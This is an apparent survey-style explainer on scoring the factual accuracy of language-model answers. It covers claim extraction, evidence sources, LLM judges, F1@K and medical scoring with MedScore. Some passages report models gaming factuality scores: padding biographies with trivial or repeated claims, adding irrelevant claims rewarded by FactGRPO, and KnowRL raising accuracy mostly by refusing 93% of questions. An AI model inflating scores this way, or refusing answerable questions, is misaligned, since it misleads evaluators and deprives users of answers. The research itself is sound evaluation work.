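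Filtering can also remove too much. Song and colleagues found that SAFE's relevance check discarded some verifiable claims. Claimify, Metropolitansky and Larson's extractor, avoids guessing by dropping a whole sentence if the context can't settle an ambiguity in it, even when other parts are clear. If the chatbot had just mentioned both water and alcohol, Claimify might be unable to tell which one "it" meant, and both temperatures would disappear from the score. Claimify also puts inferred context in brackets, as in "[Water] boils at 100 °C at sea level", so readers can see what the software added.

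People also find it hard to tell which sentences contain factual claims. In the Claimify study, three annotators made this judgment for 6,490 sentences. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.44 in the first practice round and 0.72 in the final one.

Advice is the hardest category to handle. If the chatbot had added "Use a pressure cooker at high altitude", VeriScore would have skipped it. Skipping advice matters far more in a medical answer than in one about tea.

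### Trivial and repeated claims

*Core* warns about padding answers with obvious claims such as "Mount Everest is a mountain". To measure the effect, the researchers trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, to write biographies full of obvious facts, and its FActScore rose from 54.0% to 83.0%. A version trained to repeat itself scored 78.0%.

Their filter, also called Core, works between the splitter and the judge. It requires the claims it keeps to follow from the text they came from, up to a tolerance that the user sets. It never keeps two claims if one implies the other. Among the sets of claims that meet these conditions, it chooses the one with the largest total weight. The weight of a claim c is

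w(c) = −log P(c | H)

where H is a list of things that are obviously true of any such topic and P is a language model's estimate of how likely c is, given H. For biographies, H might include "this person exists". A claim that is almost certain has a probability near 1 and a weight near 0, while a surprising claim has a large weight.

Of the seven claims about boiling, Core should keep the second, fourth, sixth and seventh. The seventh is an opinion about tea, but Core removes only trivial or duplicate claims, so a separate filter has to deal with opinions.

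With Core, scores fell to 36.2% for the biographies full of obvious facts and to 21.9% for the repetitive ones, while the ordinary ones lost only about 4 points. When Wanner and colleagues used Core with plain splitting on ordinary biographies, it cut the average list from 43 claims to 24 but lowered the score by less than a point. The filter matters most when developers train or select models by their score, because doing so without the filter rewards padding.

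### True claims about different people

Filters like Core don't help when an answer merges several people and each claim is true of one of them, as in the biography of the two Dick Hanleys. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* tested this with names that several people share. The models received Wikipedia passages, often about more than one of those people, and were asked to write a biography from them.

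The paper's corrected score, D-FActScore, groups the claims that a reader would take to be about one person, matches each group to a single Wikipedia page, and checks the group against that page. Annotators scored 100 biographies from each of three models using both the original and the corrected score.

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% |
| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9% | 83.2% |
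| Llama 2 13B | 94.8% | 78.4% |

Llama scores higher than Tulu on FActScore but lower on D-FActScore. Llama often copied sentences from the passages, and FActScore credits these regardless of which person they describe. The names were deliberately ambiguous, so the gap between the two scores would be smaller for most biographies. The automatic version of D-FActScore detected only about half of Llama's drop.

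A false connection between true claims is even harder to catch, and D-FActScore doesn't check for one. Suppose the chatbot had written that water boils at 70 °C on Everest because it is so cold there. FActScore would extract the claims about the boiling point and the cold, find both true, and miss the false explanation. The claims about causes that VeriFact adds are meant to catch this kind of error.

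### Adapting the split to the sentence or the judge

Some newer methods vary how finely they split. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *ElementCheck*, keep the sentence whole unless its structure looks complicated. Their software draws a graph with a point for each thing mentioned and a line between two points if the sentence states a checkable connection. For the boiling sentence, this could give a chain:

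sea level – 100 °C – water – 70 °C – Everest – lower air pressure

The *diameter* of a graph is the longest of the shortest routes between any two points. If the diameter is at most three lines and all the points are connected, the judge checks the sentence as a whole. The boiling sentence has a diameter of five, so the judge would check each connection separately, with the full sentence in view. If some connections remained uncertain and none was false, the software would write fuller claims about the uncertain ones and search again.

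To test this, the researchers matched an existing set of human-labelled claims to their source sentences, which gave 5,020 checked sentences from 380 answers. They compared methods by *balanced accuracy*, the average of the accuracy on each label. On 2,468 sentences that all the methods covered, ElementCheck scored 73.8% at separating supported from unsupported sentences and VeriScore scored 74.4%, which was not a significant difference. When the judge also had to distinguish refuted sentences from those with too little evidence, ElementCheck scored 57.1% and VeriScore 51.8%. ElementCheck also used fewer model calls, about 26 per answer compared with 45.

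The graph probably contributes little. Choosing the same share of sentences at random for the detailed check gave a balanced accuracy within one point of the graph's. The second search made a much bigger difference, raising balanced accuracy from 55.3% to 70.5% in a test without the graph's routing.

Other researchers train the splitter to suit the judge. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) introduced DyDecomp, which uses the judge's confidence to learn when to split. Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, found that DyDecomp hardly split at all. On long answers from Microsoft Copilot, it recognised 94% of the supported answers but only 8% of the unsupported ones. They suggest that searching for a broad claim is less likely to turn up evidence against one false part of it.

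Their own splitter is a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. It first learns from splits by a much larger model. It then receives rewards for correct formatting, claims that lead the judge to the right verdict, and meeting a checklist of claim quality. It identifies links such as causes before splitting, so its claims for the boiling sentence should resemble VeriScore's. The table shows averages over six tests. Macro-F1 is the mean of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported text.

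| Splitter | Claims per input | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore's instructions | 22.9 | 65.5% |
| DyDecomp, with a different judge | 1.7 | 65.9% |
| VeriScore's instructions | 8.3 | 69.8% |
| Llama 70B, new instructions, no training | 8.2 | 71.3% |
| Llama 8B, new instructions and training | 8.1 | 71.8% |

Training let a small model match a much larger one, but it barely raised the best score. When Magomere and colleagues dropped the checklist from the reward, leaving only format and the judge's verdicts, the model made fewer, broader claims and did worse than an untrained model on general-knowledge questions. With a different judge, the fully trained splitter had a macro-F1 of only 18.7% on the Copilot answers, so a team that changes its judge should test its splitter again.

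### What to read by hand before trusting a score

The published tests mostly cover biographies and factual questions, so anyone scoring another kind of text should read a sample of answers beside the claims extracted from them. Twenty or thirty answers are usually enough to find the common faults.

| Fault | In the boiling example | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Vague pronoun | "It boils at 100 °C" | Claims that a stranger couldn't check |
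| Lost condition | "Water boils at about 70 °C" | "If", "only" or a place in the answer but not in the claim |
| Lost link | No claim about why the temperature differs | "Because" or "so" in the answer but not in any claim |
| Padding | "Mount Everest is a mountain" | Obvious claims and near-duplicates |
| Over-filtering | Neither temperature appears | Sentences that produced no claims |
| Merged identities | Alcohol's boiling point in an answer about water | Claims that are true of different people or things |

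A reader can't see the last fault in a list of claims and has to read the whole answer to check who or what each statement is about.

The reader can restore the missing context to the faulty claims and run the judge again, as Metropolitansky and Larson's test suggests. The number of verdicts that change shows how much the splitting affects the score. If one claim in ten in the sample gets a new verdict, the splitter alone could produce a three-point gap between two chatbots.

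## Checking the claims and turning the verdicts into a score

The choice of evidence can change a score even more than the way a scorer splits the answer. Amatya and colleagues checked one model's biographies against web search results and got an average precision of 35.1%. When they checked the same claims against each person's Wikipedia page, using the same judge, the average was 14.0%.

Besides Wikipedia and the web, a scorer can use what the judge model learned in training, or compare several answers from the model that wrote the text. The scorer will miss different errors depending on which kind of evidence it uses.

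### Wikipedia or a web search

FActScore checks claims against a single Wikipedia page in a fixed copy of the site. This makes a score easier to repeat, but it also makes FActScore reject true claims that only other pages confirm.

SAFE, which Wei and colleagues released in 2024, searches the web instead:

1. A language model splits the answer into claims, using FActScore's instructions.
2. It rewrites each claim so that it makes sense on its own.
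3. It drops claims that it considers irrelevant to the question.
4. For each remaining claim, it writes a query and runs it on Google, five times by default.
5. It decides whether the results support the claim.

Wei and colleagues reported strong results for SAFE in 2024, but Song and colleagues point out that the tests covered only FActScore's biographies. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared SAFE with human raters again in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*. Three people with full internet access checked 786 claims from biographies, and the majority verdict counted as correct. The table also includes Zhao, Liu and colleagues' own method, BAFE, which tries Wikipedia first and runs one Google search for each claim that Wikipedia doesn't support.

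| Method | Agreement with raters | Cost per answer | Minutes per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 70.0% | $0.02 | 0.7 |
| SAFE | 84.5% | $0.49 | 28.7 |
| BAFE | 89.3% | $0.07 | 7.2 |

FActScore is designed to check claims only against the Wikipedia page, but the raters could look anywhere online, so every true claim missing from that page counted against it. The comparison between SAFE and BAFE is fairer, and it suggests that extra searches don't help much. SAFE's five queries often returned the same results, and Google's short snippets sometimes lacked context that a full Wikipedia page would have given. The retest again used biographies, so it gives little evidence of SAFE's accuracy on other kinds of answer.

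A web search also returns unreliable pages, and its results change over time, so some researchers search only sites they have approved. For *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had language models write an encyclopedia from memory, then checked it against Wikipedia and 133 other sites, including government sites, academic publishers and news agencies. They needed the other sites because Wikipedia covered only 56.7% of the subjects the models chose.

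### What the judge remembers

A judge can also check claims without any documents. ChatGPT did this badly in 2023, estimating InstructGPT's precision at almost twice the human figure. Newer models still do much better when given evidence. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) asked six models to label 1,738 claims as supported, refuted or lacking enough evidence. They measured macro-F1, here the mean of the F1 scores for the three labels. Random guessing would score 0.31.

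When the judges relied on memory, GPT-5.1 scored 0.55, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.60, and four smaller open models scored between 0.44 and 0.49. When they could read the passage that human annotators had relied on, all six scored between 0.69 and 0.77.

A judge working from memory is also likely to repeat some of the same factual errors as the model it is grading, especially if the two are the same model or were trained on similar text, so it would accept those errors as correct. It also has no information about anything that happened after its training.

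### Agreement among repeated answers

Self-agreement methods need no documents. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, start from the idea that a model which knows a fact will state it each time, whereas a model that is guessing will give different details. They take one main answer and then draw 20 more to the same prompt, with a setting that makes the wording and content vary. In the version that uses an LLM judge, the judge reads each sentence of the main answer beside each extra answer and says whether the extra answer supports it. The sentence's score is

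S = (number of extra answers that do not support the sentence) / (number of extra answers)

An unclear verdict counts as half. If 15 of the 20 extra answers fail to support a sentence, its score is 0.75. A high score suggests that the model made the sentence up.

The weakness is that a model can be wrong in the same way every time. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SAC3*, asked a model whether 3691 is a prime number. It is, but the model said no and gave 7 and 13 as factors. It kept saying no in further samples, although one changed the factors to 7 and 19.

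The method can also reject a correct answer. Zhang and colleagues found that ChatGPT's main answer to a question about US senators was correct, but several of its extra answers were wrong. They conclude that a model's agreement with itself is neither necessary nor sufficient for its answer to be true.

SAC3 rephrases the question and also puts it to a second model. When asked whether the only factors of 3691 are itself and one, the first model correctly said yes, contradicting its earlier answer that 3691 is not prime. SAC3 compares question-answer pairs, not just answers, because "no" to one wording can mean the same as "yes" to another.

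Zhang and colleagues measured success by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen false answer gets a worse score than a randomly chosen true one. On two sets of open questions, SAC3 reached 88.0% and 77.2%, which is 13.8 and 6.7 points higher than self-agreement alone. On two sets of yes-or-no questions, it reached 99.4% and 97.0%, but one set asked only about prime numbers, so the right answer was always yes. SAC3 can still miss an error if both models make it however the question is worded.

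Long answers make the problem worse, because each sentence has to fit the ones before it. In *IUQ*, Fan, Duan and Xu (2026) describe a model that got a historical figure's profession wrong and then invented a biography to match. Its other sampled answers were similar, but the answers varied when the researchers asked only about the profession. Their method turns each claim into up to three short questions, asks them in a separate session, and measures how far the replies contradict the original text. This can expose a guess that looked consistent across the long answers, but a false claim would still pass if the model also repeated it consistently in the short ones.

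In *HalluCounter*, Urlana, Kanumolu and colleagues (2025) train a classifier to spot patterns in the disagreement between answers. A small language model estimates whether each answer supports, contradicts or is neutral towards the other answers and the question. The classifier uses these estimates to vote on each answer, and the majority vote determines whether the model being tested is judged to tend to hallucinate on that question. The result doesn't show which claim in an answer is wrong.

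The HalluCounter paper reports average confidence above 90%, where confidence is the share of the classifier's votes that agree with its own majority. This doesn't measure accuracy, because even a unanimous vote can be wrong. The F1 scores in one set of tests ranged from 0.54 to 0.84, depending on the questions and on the model that answered them. HalluCounter is "reference-free" only once it has been trained. To train it, the researchers had a language model label thousands of answers by comparing each with a correct one.

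### Checking against a supplied document

When a chatbot has been given a document to work from, such as an article to summarise, *RefChecker* (Hu, Ru and colleagues, 2024) uses that document as the evidence. It turns the answer into *triplets*, each with two things and the relation between them, such as (sertraline, belongs to, SSRI class). A judge then labels each triplet as following from the document, contradicting it, or neither.

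People labelled about 11,000 triplets from 2,100 answers by seven models. When the models answered from memory, 25% of the triplets contradicted the evidence. The share fell to 13% when the models received web pages of mixed quality, and to 6% when they received a clean document.

Triplets also made judges more accurate. Macro-F1 was about 10 points higher than with whole answers and about 5 points higher than with sentences. Claims in FActScore's style did slightly worse than whole sentences, partly because they overlapped. But a triplet can lose a condition, just as other short claims can. For example, (Water, boils at, 70 °C) has no slot for "on Mount Everest".

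A claim is *grounded* if it can be traced to something the user said, or to a document or tool result given to the system. RefChecker can show that the claims in a summary are grounded in an article, but a claim that repeats an error in the article is still wrong.

| Evidence | What it catches well | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| One Wikipedia page | Claims that the page contradicts | Rejects true claims that the page leaves out |
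| Web search | Errors on a wide range of subjects | Accepts errors that unreliable pages repeat |
| Judge's memory | Errors about well-known facts | Accepts falsehoods that sound plausible |
| Repeated answers | Details that the model is guessing | Accepts an error that appears every time |
| Supplied document | Departures from the document | Accepts errors copied from the document |

In the part of RefChecker's own benchmark where models answered from memory, SelfCheckGPT's scores had a correlation of 0.35 with human judgements, while the best version of RefChecker reached 0.84. RefChecker had a passage containing the answer, so the gap mostly shows how much good evidence helps a checker.

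### When there is not enough evidence

Many scorers use three verdicts. Wang and colleagues instruct their judge to call a claim "supported" if the search results back every part of it and contradict none, and "refuted" if a result contradicts some part of it and no result supports that part. All other claims, including those on which the results conflict, get the label "not enough evidence". For example, Wikipedia gives two dates for the start of Tim Fischer's term as ambassador, so a claim about that date would get this label.

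Carnerero-Cano and colleagues assign similar labels by calculating the probability that each claim is true. Every claim starts at 0.5. Supporting passages raise the probability and contradicting ones lower it. The software labels a claim true if its final probability is above 0.5, false if it is below 0.5, and unverified if it is still exactly 0.5.

The inconclusive group is often large. In Song and colleagues' study, people used search results to label 320 claims and found 176 supported, 9 contradicted and 135 inconclusive. Because so few were contradicted, VeriScore combines contradicted and inconclusive claims as "unsupported". *VeriFastScore* does the same, and FActScore's judge never had a separate label for missing evidence. Counted this way, the 320 claims have a precision of 55%. Leaving out the inconclusive claims raises it to 95% (176 of 185).

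Saeed and Razniewski found a similar gap in articles by gpt-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. Wikipedia supported 68.4% of the claims, contradicted 1.2% and left 30.5% unsettled. The model's accuracy could be given as 68% or, if only the settled claims count, about 98%. Even the 1.2% is uncertain, because refutation is hard for judges to recognise. In a sample of 99 claims, the LLM judge marked 33 as refuted, but a human checker marked only 24 as refuted.

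Counting a claim as false when no evidence is found penalizes true claims about obscure subjects. But if such claims are left out, the score penalizes invented claims only when a source contradicts them, and people rarely publish pages saying that, for example, an invented award does not exist. Reporting the shares of supported, refuted and unsettled claims separately avoids the problem, and readers can still calculate a single figure from them.

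### Combining precision and recall in F1@K

Precision alone favours short answers. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-4o's precision was about 94.5% when asked for 100-word biographies, compared with 90.5% at around 500 words. The drop is better explained by the model running out of facts it could recall reliably than by early mistakes causing later ones, a possibility Min and colleagues had raised. Putting a false detail in the first sentence lowered the precision of the second by only half a point and had no lasting effect.

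SAFE introduced *F1@K* to balance precision against length, and VeriScore adopted it. It is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, where recall is the number of supported claims divided by K, capped at 1. An answer with no supported claims scores 0, so a purely comforting reply does too.

Suppose K is 20. An answer with 12 supported claims out of 20 has a precision of 0.60 and a recall of 12/20, also 0.60, so its F1 is 0.60. An answer with six supported claims out of six has a precision of 1, but its recall is only 6/20, or 0.30. Its F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.30 / 1.30, or about 0.46. The table adds a long answer with 20 unsupported claims and shows what happens when K changes.

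| Supported claims | Precision | F1@6 | F1@10 | F1@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| 12 of 20 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 20 of 40 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

With K at 6, the short and fully accurate answer scores highest by a wide margin. With K at 20, it comes last, and the answer with 20 unsupported claims comes first. Choosing K therefore means deciding how many errors a longer answer may contain before its extra facts no longer make up for them. That may be a matter of taste for a biography, but a high K could favour the more dangerous answer when the question is about medicines.

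Researchers don't agree on how to set K. Song and colleagues use the median number of claims in the answers of all the models they are testing. *Only Say What You Know* uses the median number of supported claims, which is lower. With either rule, adding a model whose answers contain many claims can change every other model's score. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) calls K "semi-arbitrary" and, instead of using it, reports the number of supported claims alongside precision. These two numbers are easier to interpret, and they let a reader see whether a model gained precision by making fewer claims.

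### Five training methods under the same scorer

An October 2026 study by Amatya and colleagues shows how much these choices matter. They set out to reproduce five methods for training models to be more accurate. The researchers behind each method had reported gains, but with different models, questions and scorers. Amatya and colleagues first rebuilt each method in a setting close to the original.

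| Method | What training encourages | Result of the reproduction |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME | Answers with higher factual precision | Factuality improved as published, but answers won 37.7% of helpfulness comparisons, not 51.2% |
| FactAlign | Answers and sentences that score well under SAFE | The released model gained 2.7 points of F1@100; a retrained one lost 2.6 |
| KnowRL | Correct short answers, or admitting ignorance | Reported accuracy rose, mostly through refusals |
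| FactGRPO | Many supported claims and few unsupported ones | Biography precision rose 1.1 points, against a published gain of 21.2 |
| FAITH | Answers suited to what the model probably knows | Precision rose 0.3 points, against 1.2 for a comparable published version |

None of the five reproduced in full. Some of the shortfall may come from the reproduction, because the FactGRPO run had about a tenth of the original training and several components of FLAME had never been released.

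KnowRL shows how a score can rise while a model becomes less useful. On 500 short factual questions, the model's accuracy rose from 2.0% to 5.7% after training, similar to the published rise. But the measure excluded refusals, and the trained model refused 93% of the questions. The original model got nine right out of 449 attempts, and the trained model got two right out of 35.

Amatya and colleagues then applied all five methods to the same model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and compared the results with the model before this training. The benchmark had two sets of short questions and two sets that required long answers, one for biographies and one for general factual requests. They used VeriScore to grade the long answers. No method was significantly better overall.

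There were two exceptions, both on biographies after irrelevant claims were removed. FAITH raised precision from 28.3% to 37.2%, but only because it had learned to answer in a word or a short sentence. Its answers averaged 0.4 supported claims, and its F1@20 was close to zero. FactGRPO raised F1@20 from 0.325 to 0.342, but the gain was no longer significant at K = 23, the median after the researchers added one more model to the pool.

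For the methods that wrote long answers, removing irrelevant claims lowered precision by 11 to 15 points on general requests and by 4 to 7 on biographies. FactGRPO's reward encouraged such claims. Asked about the garden designer Diego Suarez, a model from one training run said it had no information about him, then explained what garden designers do. This answer scored 0.93 out of 1 on the factual part of the reward. The true effect of irrelevant claims is probably somewhat smaller than the measured drops in precision, because human annotators agreed with only 55% of the filter's removals.

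The settings of the scorer made a larger difference than the training gains did:

- Evidence: replacing web search with Wikipedia lowered precision by about 20 points and changed the ranking. FLAME and FactGRPO moved from just below the original model to above it.
- Recall: the original model's biographies scored 0.442 with K at 5 and 0.331 with K at 29.
- Judge: replacing GPT-4o with an open model changed up to a third of the grades on one set of short questions, and raised the original model's accuracy from 41.6% to 46.6%.

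Amatya and colleagues conclude that each of these affects the results more than any method does. This is true when a method improves the results, but not when it makes them worse. FAITH cut accuracy on those same short questions by about 25 points, far more than changing the judge did, and the loss was clear with either judge.

Two of the researchers also checked VeriScore by hand on 300 claims. They both thought 24 of these were not claims at all. Where they gave the same label, they agreed with 97% of VeriScore's acceptances but only 65% of its rejections, so wrong rejections may lower a VeriScore considerably. The two researchers agreed with each other on just 78% of the claims, which suggests that some were hard for anyone to judge.

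The study gives good reason to distrust a gain of two or three points when the scores being compared come from different papers. But it covers only one fairly small model, trained once with each method and for less time than in the original papers, so it doesn't prove that the methods fail on larger models.

### Errors on the claims that matter most

An average over claims can also hide where a judge makes its mistakes. Niwa and colleagues collected 170 answers from eleven models to 85 questions about misleading information that had spread on Japanese social media. Health was the most common topic. They split the answers into 1,913 claims, and three annotators labelled each claim for accuracy as of a stated date and for importance to the question.

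One question was whether it is free to call an ambulance in Japan. The claim that there is normally a fee is a main claim because it answers the question directly. It is also false. The claim that the hospital may charge for treatment is supplementary. Of the claims, 25% were main, 65% were supplementary and 9% were irrelevant.

The researchers then gave six models the text of the web page the annotators had used and compared the models' verdicts with the human labels.

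| Judge | Main claims | Supplementary claims | All claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Swallow | 56.3% | 68.7% | 64.8% |
| Mistral-Nemo-Ja | 64.8% | 72.5% | 69.9% |
| Qwen3-Swallow | 69.7% | 75.4% | 74.1% |
| LLM-jp-4 | 71.0% | 74.6% | 74.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 70.7% | 74.7% | 74.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 67.0% | 77.0% | 74.6% |

Every judge was less accurate on main claims, the ones that answer the user's question, than on other claims, although the difference was statistically significant for only three judges. The mix of labels was almost the same for both kinds of claim, so it doesn't explain the gap. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest overall accuracy, but three other judges were more accurate on main claims, so someone who chose a judge by overall accuracy would get more wrong verdicts on those claims than with any of the three.

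The study also varied how much text the judge models were given. When they had to find the evidence in up to ten web pages, instead of being given the right passage, the gap between the best and worst models grew from 0.08 to 0.25 in macro-F1. The two commercial models handled the extra text best. A judge that does well when given the evidence may therefore do much worse in a scorer that has to search for it.

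Giving the judge the original question and the full answer caused a different problem. The commercial models changed relatively little, but all four open models became much less accurate because they began to accept almost every claim. LLM-jp-4 labelled 54% of claims as supported when given the right passage, and 93% when also given the answer the claims came from, even though its instructions said to use the answer only to work out what a claim referred to. DnDScore adds much less text, since it shows the judge a short claim beside a fuller version, but a team that gives a small judge model a whole conversation for context should first test it on claims known to be false.

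## MedScore: splitting medical advice into claims that can be checked

A judge can't do much to verify the claim "Rest it", even with good evidence. Such sentences are rare in biographies but common in medical replies. In 2025, researchers at Johns Hopkins University released MedScore, which follows FActScore's overall procedure but has a splitter designed for medical advice and can check claims against medical literature.

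Suppose someone with a twisted ankle gets this reply:

> I'm sorry, that sounds painful. I treated a runner with the same injury last year, and she was fine. A mild ankle sprain usually heals within a few weeks. Rest it, and take ibuprofen if you don't have a stomach ulcer. If you can't put weight on it, get an X-ray.

A splitter that expects biographies might produce claims like these, which are invented for illustration.

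| Claim | Problem |
|---|---|
| The speaker is sorry | Bedside manner, which no source can confirm |
| The speaker treated a runner last year | A personal story that no medical source records |
| A mild ankle sprain usually heals within a few weeks | None |
| Rest it | An instruction, and "it" could be anything |
| You don't have a stomach ulcer | A condition that has turned into a statement about the reader |
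| Get an X-ray | An instruction that has lost its condition |

If the judge accepted only the claim about healing, the reply would score one out of six, or 17%, although its advice is reasonable.

### The faults MedScore tries to avoid

MedScore aims to reduce three faults in particular: lost conditions, vague references and claims that the splitter has made up.

Losing a condition does more damage in medicine than in most subjects, because the exception is often what keeps someone safe. It can also lead a judge to reject good advice or accept bad advice. "Get an X-ray" is bad advice for most twisted ankles, so a judge might reject it even though the original sentence was right. If the reply had instead said to take ibuprofen *especially* with a stomach ulcer, a splitter that dropped the condition might produce "Ibuprofen can be taken for a sprained ankle". The judge would accept that claim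 without checking the dangerous part of the sentence.

Vague references, such as "She was fine" and "Rest it", are the pronoun problem again.

A made-up claim is one that the answer doesn't contain. A language model has learned a lot of medicine in training, so while splitting the ankle reply it might add that ibuprofen reduces swelling. That is true, so it would raise the score of a reply that never mentioned swelling. A false addition would lower the reply's score for the splitter's mistake.

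MedScore's main remedy is a new prompt. It asks a language model for claims that stand on their own and keep the conditions they depend on, and it includes eight worked examples. FActScore's prompt also has eight, but they come from biographies, so they give the model no practice with instructions or "if" clauses. Applied to the ankle reply, MedScore's approach should give roughly this list:

- A mild ankle sprain usually heals within a few weeks.
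- Rest is recommended for a sprained ankle.
- People with a sprained ankle can take ibuprofen if they don't have a stomach ulcer.
- People who can't put weight on a sprained ankle should get an X-ray.

The claims leave out the sympathy and the runner, and a medical source could address all of them. VeriScore, which Song and colleagues designed to skip advice, would probably keep only the first claim. It would then give the reply 100%, the same score it would give a reply that recommended ibuprofen to people with ulcers.

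Rewriting an instruction as a statement such as "Rest is recommended" makes it possible to check, but leaves out who recommends it. Guidance on sprains has shifted from long rest towards early movement, so a medical library may contain passages on both sides. The judge then has to decide what to do when the sources disagree.

### AskDocsAI, PUMA and the quality of the claims

MedScore uses two sets of answers. AskDocsAI has 300, which a language model wrote by expanding doctors' replies on AskDocs, a Reddit forum for health questions. The expanded answers read like a chatbot's, and although the original replies came from doctors, the model's additions could be wrong. The other set, PUMA, contains answers from Yahoo's old question-and-answer site, where anybody could reply.

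To compare the splitters, two annotators judged whether each claim was valid, meaning fit to be checked. A valid claim can still be false.

| Splitter | Claims | Share valid | Number valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 75 | 18.7% | 14 |
| MedScore | 39 | 71.8% | 28 |
| VeriScore | 10 | 90.0% | 9 |

MedScore extracted twice as many valid claims as FActScore from about half as many attempts, and three times as many valid claims as VeriScore. VeriScore's list had the smallest share of invalid claims, but it was very short.

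All of these figures come from three responses. The annotators' agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.68, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is decent, but a number of claims could still be disputed, and changing a single label would move VeriScore's percentage by ten points. A few changed labels could not explain the gap between FActScore and MedScore, but three responses are too few to show how the splitters compare over hundreds of answers with different styles and subjects. The comparison is best read as showing that the biography prompt fails badly on some medical text, and that filtering out advice leaves little to check.

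The number of claims also varies widely with the text. MedScore produced 13 per response in this comparison, but 170 per answer in *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), a study of errors that medical grading schemes miss. The simplified version of SAFE already used in that study produced 36 per answer. The study dropped MedScore because checking every claim with GPT-4.1 would have exceeded its budget. The medical corpus, which needed about 300 GB of memory and 646 GB of disk space, was another obstacle.

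### Six scores for the same answers

In MedScore, a judge such as GPT-4o can check claims against any of three sources: what it learned in training, passages retrieved from a medical corpus, or a text that the user supplies, such as the doctor's original reply. If the user supplies the doctor's reply, it becomes a reference answer, and the judge would then reject any true statement that the model added during the expansion.

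The table shows the AskDocsAI scores for the first two options. Each row lists the results for the three splitters from lowest to highest.

| Evidence | Lowest | Middle | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's own knowledge | 32% | 70% | 82% |
| Medical corpus | 45% | 63% | 65% |

On the same answers, changing the splitter moves the score by up to 50 points when GPT-4o is the judge and by up to 20 points when claims are checked against the corpus.

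Fragments such as "Get an X-ray" leave out the conditions under which the advice applies, so the judge may reject many of them. Keeping the conditions prevents some of those rejections. Skipping advice also changes the score, because the remaining claims are mostly general statements about illnesses and medicines, which may be more or less accurate than the advice.

Switching from GPT-4o to the corpus lowered the highest score by at least 17 points and the middle one by at least 5. One reason is that judges that work from memory are lenient. Another is that the corpus, like Wikipedia, leaves out many true statements. Most doctors would agree that a bag of frozen peas can serve as an ice pack, but a search of journal abstracts and textbooks may not find a passage that supports this. The judge will then probably mark the claim false.

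The lowest score, by contrast, rose by at least 13 points. Retrieved passages probably raise the scores of badly split claims. GPT-4o has no basis for judging "Take ibuprofen" by itself, but a search on those words will find passages about ibuprofen that a lenient judge can treat as support. If so, the higher score isn't evidence of better checking.

We can't tell which, if any, of the six scores is right, because AskDocsAI has no doctors' labels showing which claims are true. MedScore advises against relying on any single score, and the table supports that advice. But a reader given six scores still doesn't know which to believe, and a developer could pick the most flattering. The advice is most useful for comparing chatbots. If one chatbot beats another with every splitter and every source, the result is less likely to come from the scorer's settings. Checking whether any of the scores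 is accurate requires comparing the verdicts with those of doctors.

### How many errors does it catch?

MedScore's first author later led a test of this kind. *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) used MedExpert, a set of 540 medical questions and answers on mental health and prenatal care. Clinicians in the two specialties had marked the false passages and explained why they were false.

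The team first had five clinicians recheck 225 sentences that the original annotators had marked as wrong. The clinicians confirmed a factual error in only 86. They cleared many of the others entirely and decided that some of the complaints were general comments or concerned missing information. So even among specialists, a second review did not confirm well over half of the reported errors. The clinicians could see the verdicts of six LLM judges while they worked, which may have biased their decisions towards those verdicts.

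The researchers then split the answers with MedScore and searched for evidence in 30.3 million passages from medical abstracts, textbooks and a clinical reference work. They left out the Wikipedia part of MedScore's usual corpus, partly because searches could return lines from medical dramas.

They also replaced the true-or-false verdict. Earlier work on MedScore had found that the judge marked a claim "true" only when it had exact support, but marked claims "false" for many different reasons. The new judge could mark a claim as supported, refuted, without evidence, or ambiguous if the passages conflicted. A sentence counted as wrong if any of its claims did.

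The table shows the results with GPT-5.4 as the judge and the best of four search programs. The counts are calculated from the published percentages, and the last row is added for comparison.

| Verdicts counted as errors | Sentences flagged | Confirmed errors caught, of 86 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuted | 39 | 22 | 35.2% |
| Refuted or no evidence | 77 | 36 | 44.2% |
| Refuted, no evidence or ambiguous | 102 | 48 | 51.1% |
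| None: flag every sentence | 225 | 86 | 55.3% |

When it counted only refuted claims as errors, the system missed about three-quarters of the errors. Treating every doubtful claim as false, as a two-way verdict does, caught more than twice as many errors but raised false alarms from 17 to 54. Flagging every sentence would have produced a higher F1 than any of these settings.

This is a hard test because every sentence in it had worried at least one clinician. Even the correct ones are probably less clear-cut than ordinary medical text. But results were also poor on the full set of answers, where the original annotators had marked 224 of about 10,000 sentences as wrong. Flagging sentences only for refuted claims caught 17% of those errors. The published F1 of 8.4% implies that the annotators had marked only about one in eighteen of the flagged sentences as wrong.

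### Why better search and bigger models didn't help

The choice of search model greatly affected how accurate the answers appeared. Huang and colleagues compared MedCPT, a search model trained on medical text, with Qwen3, a general-purpose one, while keeping the judge and corpus fixed.

| Verdict on each claim | MedCPT | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 65.0% | 78.3% |
| Refuted | 5.0% | 7.1% |
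| No evidence | 26.0% | 8.0% |
| Ambiguous | 4.0% | 6.6% |

A team that reported only the share of supported claims would see it rise by 13 points even though the answers had not changed. With MedCPT, many of the claims that would have counted as false under a two-way verdict were ones for which the search had failed to find evidence.

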